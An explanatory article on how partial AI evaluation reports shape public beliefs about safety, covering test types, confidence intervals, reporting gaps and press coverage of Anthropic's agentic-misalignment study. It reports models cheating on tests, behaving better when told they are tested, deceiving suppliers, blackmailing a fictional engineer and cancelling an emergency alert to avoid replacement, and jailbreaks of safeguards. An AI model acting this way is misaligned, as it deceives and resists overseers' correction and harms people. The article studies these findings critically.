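# How the public forms beliefs about AI safety trends from partial evaluation reports

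## What an evaluation report is and what "safer" can mean

An evaluation report is a public account of tests on an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model's developer or an outside body may write it. Most people never open one. They see the results in headlines, charts, screenshots or chatbot summaries, and use those to judge whether AI is getting safer.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published in July 2026 on the technology site The Next Web, reported that five leading models had all taken banned shortcuts in a British government test. Its source was *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI wrote that the models attempted to cheat "some of the time", that calling this cheating did not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, and that cheating showed no clear trend as models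 grew more capable.

The headline is close to AISI's own wording, "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat", but without the word "attempted". It also omits the frequency, which Constantin gave further down as between 7.8% and 14.1% of attempts, depending on the model, and the fact that the true rates could be higher. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating, expected it to miss some cases, and so presented its rates as lower bounds. Five months later, Cawley (2026) reported on TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. That story drew on a different test, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, so the two headlines do not show a change over time.

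### Who publishes, and in what form

The longest reports come from developers. A developer usually publishes a system card (or model card) with a major new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a website with separate pages on topics such as inventing facts, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. Developers also correct these documents after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and the next day removed a quotation that it had credited to the wrong model.

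A risk report uses test results to support an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does this for Mythos Preview, with some passages redacted. Publication is now partly a legal matter. Anthropic says its risk assessments serve several regimes, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer, publish in shorter forms. Gray Swan keeps a public tracker with 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and 78 reports on individual models. The non-profit METR is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete. Of all governments, Britain's publishes most visibly, through AISI, which issues posts on single models and broad surveys. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government described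 its first survey as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation".

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an "AI Safety Index" that grades companies on their practices. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a separate "Safety Index" that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Despite the nearly identical names, a company could do well on one index and badly on the other.

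### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Testers want to see the model's full ability, so they may connect it to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of this sort in which agents (models that act through software over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

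A high score on a capability test is worrying because it means the model has a skill that somebody could use if nothing prevented it. It doesn't show that the model would use the skill unasked. A low score is less reassuring than it seems, because the testers may not have found everything the model can do. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a leading model gained nearly ten percentage points on one set of cyber tasks after staff improved its tools and instructions.

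A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6%. A bad result shows that the model will misbehave in at least some situations without anyone asking it to. The test doesn't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use, and the scenario may be contrived, as in the 2025 test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer.

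A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold up against people trying to misuse it. Testers act as attackers and write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the protections. They report either the effort this took or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain what the safeguard should block. AISI needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse that worked on one system, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

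The developer of a hosted model can often repair a failed safeguard without changing the model itself, but an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan puts the chance of a break in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at 2.9% per attempt. If attempts were independent, which is a strong assumption, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one break in 24 attempts. A break does not by itself give the attacker a weapon, since AISI's measure of compliance does not capture whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

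*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) warns against confusing results from before a developer adds safeguards with results from afterwards. The earlier results describe the model, while the later ones describe the model plus the filters and monitoring around it. A reader who sees only the later figure may credit the model with safety that comes from the safeguards.

One evaluation can give evidence about both capability and propensity. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, six times. Their earnings measured capability, and GPT-6 Sol earned the most, averaging $14,428. Their methods were evidence of propensity, since all three deceived their suppliers.

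### Runs, rates and intervals

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one test task. The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. For its trends report, AISI generally ran each task ten times per model. The success rate is the share of runs in which the behavior being counted occurred, so a high rate can be bad if testers are counting cheating. Constantin reported 475 runs for each model in the AISI test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, or about 67 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, or about 37.

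Another 475 runs would have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the underlying rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole test. For a rate p over n independent runs, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives roughly 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 5% to 10% for Mythos Preview, so the difference between those two is probably real. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, with a range of about 9% to 14%, so its apparent improvement on GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Repeated attempts at one task tend to give the same result, so the runs are not fully independent and the true ranges are probably wider. Even a result of no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

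A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that the model behaves differently in a test than elsewhere. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behavior. AISI noted in 2025 that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. Because the models were told about the test, it does not establish how often they work that out unaided.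 Still, there are now at least two explanations for a low cheating rate in Fable 5.2. The model may rarely cheat, or it may cheat less when it thinks it is being tested, and the rate alone cannot separate the two.

### Five things "safer" can mean

Someone who hears that models are getting safer may take it to mean that the models have fewer dangerous capabilities, that they behave better in tests, that their safeguards are stronger, that AI does less harm in total, or that AI companies have become more responsible. Evaluation reports offer direct evidence on capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, but much weaker evidence on how responsible the companies are and very little on total harm.

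Dangerous capability is rising. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 the best ones completed half. Safeguards have improved on some systems over the same period, although AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Greater capability does not seem to bring stronger safeguards by itself. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defence.

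An honest journalist could have concluded either "safer" or "less safe" from Anthropic's system card of September 2026, because several of these measures moved in different directions. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 was also its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In automated tests, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the new model's scores.

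The pattern recurred three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Those refusal tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

A model can behave better than earlier models and still pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin and, in the same passage, judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the two sentences together. They are consistent because, as Anthropic reasons in its risk report, a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview was better at getting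 round restrictions than earlier models, and people used it with more autonomy. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Risk also depends on how much a model is used. If a new model misbehaves at half the rate of an older one but handles ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents.

Total harm depends on many things that testing a single model can't cover, including other people's models. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are particularly hard to protect because users can easily remove the training that makes them refuse requests. It estimated that these models trail the leading closed models by four to eight months. Total harm could therefore grow even while the best-protected products improve. It could also shrink as models become more capable, if defenders benefit more than attackers.

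A bad finding can be a sign of good conduct by a company. Anthropic's April risk report disclosed errors in the company's own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. A developer that looked less hard might have had less to disclose, and a reader who counted bad findings would wrongly rank that developer above Anthropic.

### How a risk message grows or shrinks

Researchers were studying the gap between expert findings and public reactions long before it became an issue for AI. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor cause great public concern, while well-documented ones such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt attract little. Their main example of a minor risk causing great concern was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. They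 thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power.

Their account borrows from communications theory. An event, or a report about it, sends out signals, which are pieces of information about the risk. Scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, circles of friends and others receive the signals, interpret them and pass them on. The paper calls each of these people or groups an "amplification station". Each station strengthens some signals and weakens others, and may add or drop some. The process can heighten the public response (amplification) or dampen it (attenuation), and the name "social amplification of risk" covers both. The response has further consequences, such as new regulation or a loss of trust, and these can change the original risk.

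Scientists are on that list because they can be the first to filter the information. In 1984, when the public was intensely concerned about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a fumigant, ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air. The cheating story of July 2026 is somewhat similar, because the sweeping sentence in the headline came from AISI.

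The 1988 paper offered only a "fledgling conceptual framework", and in *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) still call it "a conceptual framework and not a theory". They add social media to the stations and cite an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as ten people passed them along. Some critics object that nobody can test the framework, so it only helps to describe a controversy afterwards. In the same journal issue, a study of the American opioid crisis found it useful for organising the history but not for prediction.

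Another criticism is that the framework treats the experts' assessment as correct and everything later as distortion. The 1988 paper rejected this contrast between "true" and "distorted" risk, though the term "amplification" does suggest it. The problem is smaller for evaluation news, because readers can compare a headline with the report it cites without knowing the real size of the risk. They can check whether the headline includes the frequency, test conditions and stated uncertainty, and whether any omissions make the result sound worse or better.

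## What evaluation reports leave out and why

A reader can check a headline against the evaluation report it cites, but the reports themselves leave out much of the context a reader needs. Testers often publish scores without the settings that produced them, and developers announce conclusions without explaining how the scores support them. Many models have no public safety result.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

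In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much evaluation reports leave out. By 4 June 2026 they had pooled about 101,900 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The scores came from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that collects output from standard testing software, results copied from public leaderboards and direct contributions. The benchmark descriptions came from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write documentation from papers and code repositories. The audit was a by-product of their main project, a common format for reporting results.

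To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know at least how the tester set up the model. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the test plan and any limits the tester imposed. Each entry in this part of the audit was one model's score on one measure in one benchmark. Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the required details. No agent entry included the plan or the limits.

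Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across the 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which the repository held results from both, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

A score can be correct even if its temperature setting is missing. The original report may state the temperature, since a leaderboard can drop such details before anyone copies the result into the repository. Even with both settings, an attempt to reproduce a score could fail, because results also vary with factors the audit did not cover, such as hardware, and the developer may have changed the model since the test without announcing it. The 96.5% is best read as the share of results that an outsider could not begin to reproduce from the public record the audit collected.

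The audit's figure for documentation is easier to misread. Reuel and colleagues checked each benchmark for 28 fields, including its goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations, and the median benchmark had three of them, or 10.7%. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and the rest got almost no credit, however well their creators had documented them elsewhere. Because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description on file, the median reflects that gap more than the quality of the typical benchmark's documentation. Among the benchmarks on which testers had tried OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. Even complete documentation isn't evidence of good testing, though Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present it that way.

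Readers also have few chances to compare different testers' results. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The audit found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's range (five points on a scale from 0 to 100). Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model, which would also be a reporting failure.

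The 181 cases are a tiny part of the collection, so they don't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. When Reuel and colleagues counted by combination of model and benchmark instead, only 7.2% of those with several reporters diverged. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a test of 200 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points on either side, so two careful testers could easily differ by more than five points.

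The audit covers benchmarks in general, including mathematics, coding and law. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This is mildly good news for anyone following safety, although a language model assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names and people then checked its work. The audit provides little evidence about system cards, because developers devise many of their own tests for these documents, and an in-house scenario that nobody else can run is unlikely to appear in a collection of public benchmarks.

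### From results to conclusions

A tester who fully documents the tests can still leave out the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper about a major machine-learning conference, distinguishes several claims that a developer might base on tests: that a dangerous capability is absent, that a model has not crossed a risk threshold, that the safeguards are adequate, that the testing was sufficient to justify a release, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. A score alone establishes none of these. The proposed standards would apply to any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever its main finding, so that authors could not avoid them by declining to draw a conclusion.

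In 2025, critics argued that leading AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly failed to support their conclusions. For example, OpenAI tested whether its o3 model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would put it in the company's "high risk" category. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability but had not reached it.

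OpenAI's published evidence on o3 included four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described it as approaching saturation, meaning that the test was becoming too easy to measure further progress. A model that had crossed the threshold could have produced the same scores. OpenAI may have had good reasons to conclude that o3 hadn't crossed it, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from guiding a novice through it. But OpenAI didn't explain how it had weighed the results or what score would have changed its mind, so readers couldn't tell from the scores whether the conclusion was right.

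The critics also complained about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic warned readers that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the gap. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. Both scores are valid, though they measure different things. A person who can retry a task or choose the best of several outputs will get a result closer to the higher score, so a reader who sees only the lower one will probably underestimate the model.

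A reader can also misjudge which results a developer is relying on. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its staff explained that they had not meant the system card's chapter on the model's behaviour as an argument that the model was safe. One of them had felt nervous about the findings and wanted readers to be able to decide whether they should be nervous too. The staff thought the release was safe because they believed the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, and the evidence for that was in a different chapter. Somebody who read only the chapter on behaviour would have missed this argument, whether they found the chapter alarming or reassuring.

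Developers' documents from 2026 address some of this criticism. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the reasoning behind its overall judgement, so outsiders can see which steps to dispute. But in September, Cotra (2026) found in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI were "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra also thought that no company had made public claims covering all the important questions.

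Cotra adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or training that taught the models to game the tests. How a developer used its tests during training therefore matters. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's staff acknowledged that they had not held any test back until the end, but said they had avoided training the model on close copies of the tests for serious deception.

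Cotra works with METR, which carries out the kind of outside investigation the essay recommends, and so has a stake in the argument. The essay is also specifically about loss of control. Its argument would still hold if developers had become better at explaining their biology and cyber results, which reporting standards such as STREAM, for chemical and biological tests, now call for. On loss of control, though, the complaint made in 2025 seems to have changed little by late 2026.

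Some omissions have ordinary explanations. Anthropic's staff learned more about Claude Opus 4 from many small improvised probes than from a few large standard tests, but the standard tests were much easier to write up. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone develop such weapons, and published test questions can end up in later models' training data. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra, who calls openness the "north star" of that work, concedes that limited staff time and the need for redactions rule out complete disclosure.

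### Missing safety results

Two tables in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, show that the developers of seven well-known models reported capability results more often than safety results. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five of 63 on nine benchmarks for "responsible AI", a category that includes safety, bias and factual accuracy. Three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

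Stanford HAI cautions that the blanks don't mean the companies ignore safety. They run internal tests and hire or assign people to attack their models, but they rarely report results on shared benchmarks. Some of the nine benchmarks may also no longer be useful. On HELM Safety, a standard collection of safety tests, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, so the scores do little to distinguish them. A developer could reasonably replace such a test with a harder one of its own. Readers would then learn more about that model but couldn't use the new test to compare it with other developers' models.

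The same survey found that AI companies had become less transparent. It relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their effects after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. An average can fall because less open companies join the list or because the questions change, so these figures don't show that any particular developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. A company could lose most of its points in those areas and still publish a thorough account of its safety tests.

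Developers publish nothing about the safety of many models. An article in China Economic Review (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had a result available by launch. For 813, it found no safety disclosure of any kind. The companies may have tested these models privately. Because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, the figure can't show whether they disclose less than American ones. It also gives every release equal weight, so it is a poor guide to disclosure for the most powerful models. Still, a developer can release hundreds of models without publishing anything that could produce an alarming headline.

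### Transparency or marketing

Journalists can only write about published results, so a developer that reports bad behaviour can seem more dangerous than an equally flawed competitor that reports nothing.

After Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 4, people on social media called the findings "alarming" and "wild". In a Fortune column, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) called the results transparent and wanted other companies to be equally open, but feared that the backlash would lead companies to disclose less. Goldman argued that hiding bad results would breed mistrust and make the risks harder to deal with. Goldman also disapproved of headlines about an evil AI, which could leave people wondering whether their chatbot was plotting against them.

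Anthropic expected openness to have the opposite effect on its competitors. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led the company's AI platform products, told Goldman that sharing its safety standards put pressure on all developers to improve, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

There is little evidence yet that backlash makes companies disclose less. Goldman's examples of companies holding back were OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it said the model was not "frontier", and Google, which published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. These events took place in March and April 2025, before the reaction to Claude Opus 4 in May, so that reaction can't have caused them. The companies may have been responding to earlier backlash, or they may have been in a hurry.

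Leaving a test out of a report helps a developer only if readers don't assume the worst about the missing result. If they did, a developer with mediocre results would do better to publish them. In practice, most people probably don't know which tests a developer has left out, and tests that nobody ran don't come up in the news.

Forcing developers to reveal all their testing might not solve the problem. Herresthal (2020) uses an economic model of an agent who runs tests and a decision maker who demands stronger evidence than the agent does before approving something. If the decision maker can observe the testing, the agent may stop early, even when more tests could have benefited both. The decision maker is sometimes better off if the agent can test in private and choose which genuine results to reveal. For AI, this suggests that a developer who must publish every result might avoid the tests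 most likely to produce a bad one. But the model fits a regulator deciding on a release better than it fits the public, which doesn't approve releases and sees a small selection of results through the news.

Other critics doubt that alarming disclosures hurt the developer, because customers and investors can also take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* covered a podcast in which OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of using fear to market Claude Mythos Preview. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and has an interest in making the accusation, but it could still be true.

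Anthropic's announcement of Mythos shows why the charge is plausible. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described how the company held the model back from general release as too dangerous, but gave it to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits for this work. This was a safety measure, and it also introduced the product to some of the world's largest technology companies. Platformer's reporter still found the episode unsettling because the dangerous abilities had come from general improvements to the model, not from special training in hacking.

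People who complain about AI companies' marketing don't all object to the same thing. Brennan's *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'* (2026), in the Irish Examiner, reported that Irish experts questioned the evidence for a warning that advanced AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories take that danger very seriously. They object that Anthropic presents itself as the safe company while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Because they object to the company's conduct and branding in general, they could welcome every test result it publishes without changing their minds.

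A disclosure can be both sincere and good for business, so evidence that it brought in customers would not prove that the developer published it for that reason. What the developer chose to disclose would be better evidence of its motive. A company that was mainly advertising would publicise results that make its model seem formidable, such as skill at hacking, and leave out dull or embarrassing failures. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation. This counts somewhat against a pure marketing explanation, since few customers would choose a model because of such an admission, but a reputation for candour is valuable too. An outside auditor could provide a better check by comparing the full list of tests a developer had run with the list it published.

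Independent tests of the same model would show critics who doubt the danger whether the developer had exaggerated it. The tests would reveal less about the developer's motive for issuing the warning, because even an accurate warning can be good publicity.

Researchers could measure the effects of disclosure more directly by tracking customers' trust, sales and competitors' reports before and after a company publishes an alarming result. Competitors should publish less after a backlash if Goldman's fear is right, and more if Anthropic is right. Researchers could also run an experiment in which people read about a developer that reports a troubling result, a clean result or nothing, and then rate how safe and capable its model seems. If readers trusted the silent developer most, that would support the worry that disclosure brings punishment. If they also rated the model with the troubling result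 as the most capable and wanted to use it, that would support the critics too. Nobody appears to have published such a study of real AI disclosures.

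## How a staged test became a news story about blackmail

The best-known result in Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 takes up three paragraphs. It appeared in headlines, a congressional hearing and a video clip with millions of views. Anthropic later published a larger version of the test and an account of the cause, so readers can check most of the retellings against a source.

### The test in the system card

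Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

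The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing the model's values. When the emails implied that the new system had different values, the model made the threat even more often, but Anthropic gave no figure. Anthropic also didn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

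Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and that the model did not seem to tend toward them in ordinary use.

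Blackmail can be "rare" even at a rate of 84%, because that rate covers only tasks that resemble the test. The chance of blackmail on any given task also depends on how often tasks resemble the test, which Anthropic did not measure. If one task in a million did, an 84% rate would produce less than one attempt per million tasks. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably rises as companies give AI agents more access to their email.

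Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk. It added that the risk could increase somewhat because Opus 4 was more capable than earlier models and people would probably use it with more powerful tools.

### What the coverage kept and what it lost

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* was a careful article despite its alarming headline. It reported that the company was fictional, that the model had to choose between blackmail and replacement, that the model preferred ethical means, and that Anthropic did not consider this a major new risk. Fortune (2025) and Goldman's column in the same magazine also explained that the scenario was fictional and left the model only two real options.

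Some shorter accounts dropped nearly all of this. One news feed's summary of an article about the launch, headlined *This AI Is Starting to Blackmail Developers Who Try to Uninstall It*, includes the 84% figure without its condition, and a reader could easily think that real developers had received threats.

The most widely shared version came nine months later, in February 2026, when the campaign group ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at a conference. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* reports that the clip drew 3.7 million views on X. McGregor said that a model has "extreme reactions" if told it will be shut off, and that it could blackmail the engineer responsible.

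| Account | Described the scenario as fictional? | Mentioned the limited options? | Gave the rate with its condition? | Suggested ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | No rate | Only in the headline |
| Fortune | Yes | Yes | "Most" scenarios | No |
| Goldman | Yes | Yes | "Frequently" | No |
| *This AI Is Starting to Blackmail Developers Who Try to Uninstall It* | Only as "testing" | No | 84%, no condition | Yes, in the headline |
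| McGregor's remarks, as quoted by Green | No | No | No rate | Yes, by implication |

These few examples are not a representative sample. Some other writers were more precise than anyone in the table except Anthropic. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* gave the 84% figure with its exact condition. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage containing the figure, and the blogger John Gruber (2025) quoted the caveats at length. Headlines, summaries and spoken remarks lost the most context, and they are also the easiest to share.

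The coverage was right about the central facts. The model wrote threats at a high rate, and more readily than earlier models. The setting was fictional, but the test still revealed something about the model's behaviour.

The BBC headline was wrong about what triggered the behaviour, because telling the model about its removal was not enough. Anthropic had also supplied the compromising secret, the instruction about long-term goals and a situation with no other way out. Without these details, the finding sounds worse than it was. It sounds milder than it was when a report gives the 84% figure without saying that it came from the version of the test in which the model had less reason to resist.

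Some accounts also combined separate findings. A PC Gamer headline paired the 84% with a finding that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, had made that finding about an early version, which had severe problems with obeying harmful instructions. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic believed it had largely fixed the problems before release, but it had no results from the same tests on the final model. The PC Gamer article did warn that the 84% "requires context".

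Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called Level 3, than it had used for any earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* explained that the rating was largely about whether the model could help people produce nuclear and biological weapons. Some coverage also mistakenly presented the stricter safeguards as a response to the blackmail.

### Sixteen models

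In June 2025, Anthropic published a fuller account, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each played "Alex", an AI that managed email for a fictional company and discovered that an executive was having an affair.

The researchers varied two pressures on the model. In some versions, the executive was about to replace it. In some versions, the researchers had given it a goal, usually to serve American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the share of runs that ended in blackmail for seven of the models.

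| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone. This is important evidence that the pressures caused the behaviour, and it shows that access to a damaging secret was not enough on its own.

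Opus 4's 84% in the system card and its later 96% came from different set-ups, so the increase does not mean the model had become worse. The closest comparison to the 84% is the 86% in the version where the model faced only replacement, and where the emails also described the new system as having the same goals.

The table isn't a fair ranking of developers either. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and they didn't look for scenarios in which other companies' models were especially likely to misbehave. To close off alternatives, they implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. They acknowledged that putting the important facts so close together might have made models more likely to use them, and compared this effect to Chekhov's gun.

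The wider scope of the study did reach the general press. VentureBeat reported that models from every major provider had shown a willingness to sabotage their employers, and Fortune noted that Anthropic had limited the models' choices. FOX 29, a local American television station, ran the headline *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* on its website. The first part of that headline came from a further test, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in an overheated server room. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived", but most of the ten models in the results cancelled the alert more than half the time.

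Differences between models and between versions of the test were reported less accurately. The Donut (2025), a newsletter, reported that most AI models would blackmail at least 75% of the time, even if told that their replacement would achieve the same goals. Only two of the 16 models reached 75% in that version of the test, compared with nine in the version with both pressures.

Anthropic had made this kind of mistake more likely. The first chart in its post showed five well-known models, all with blackmail rates of at least 79%, and the full chart with the low scores came much further down. Willison's summary, though otherwise careful about the caveats, reproduced the five-model chart. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* did report lower figures, including Llama's result and, in an adapted version of the test, rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for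 its o4-mini.

Aengus Lynch, who led the study, also overstated the finding. In May he wrote on X that blackmail occurred "across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given", and the BBC quoted him. In the June results, four of the 16 models never resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only pressure.

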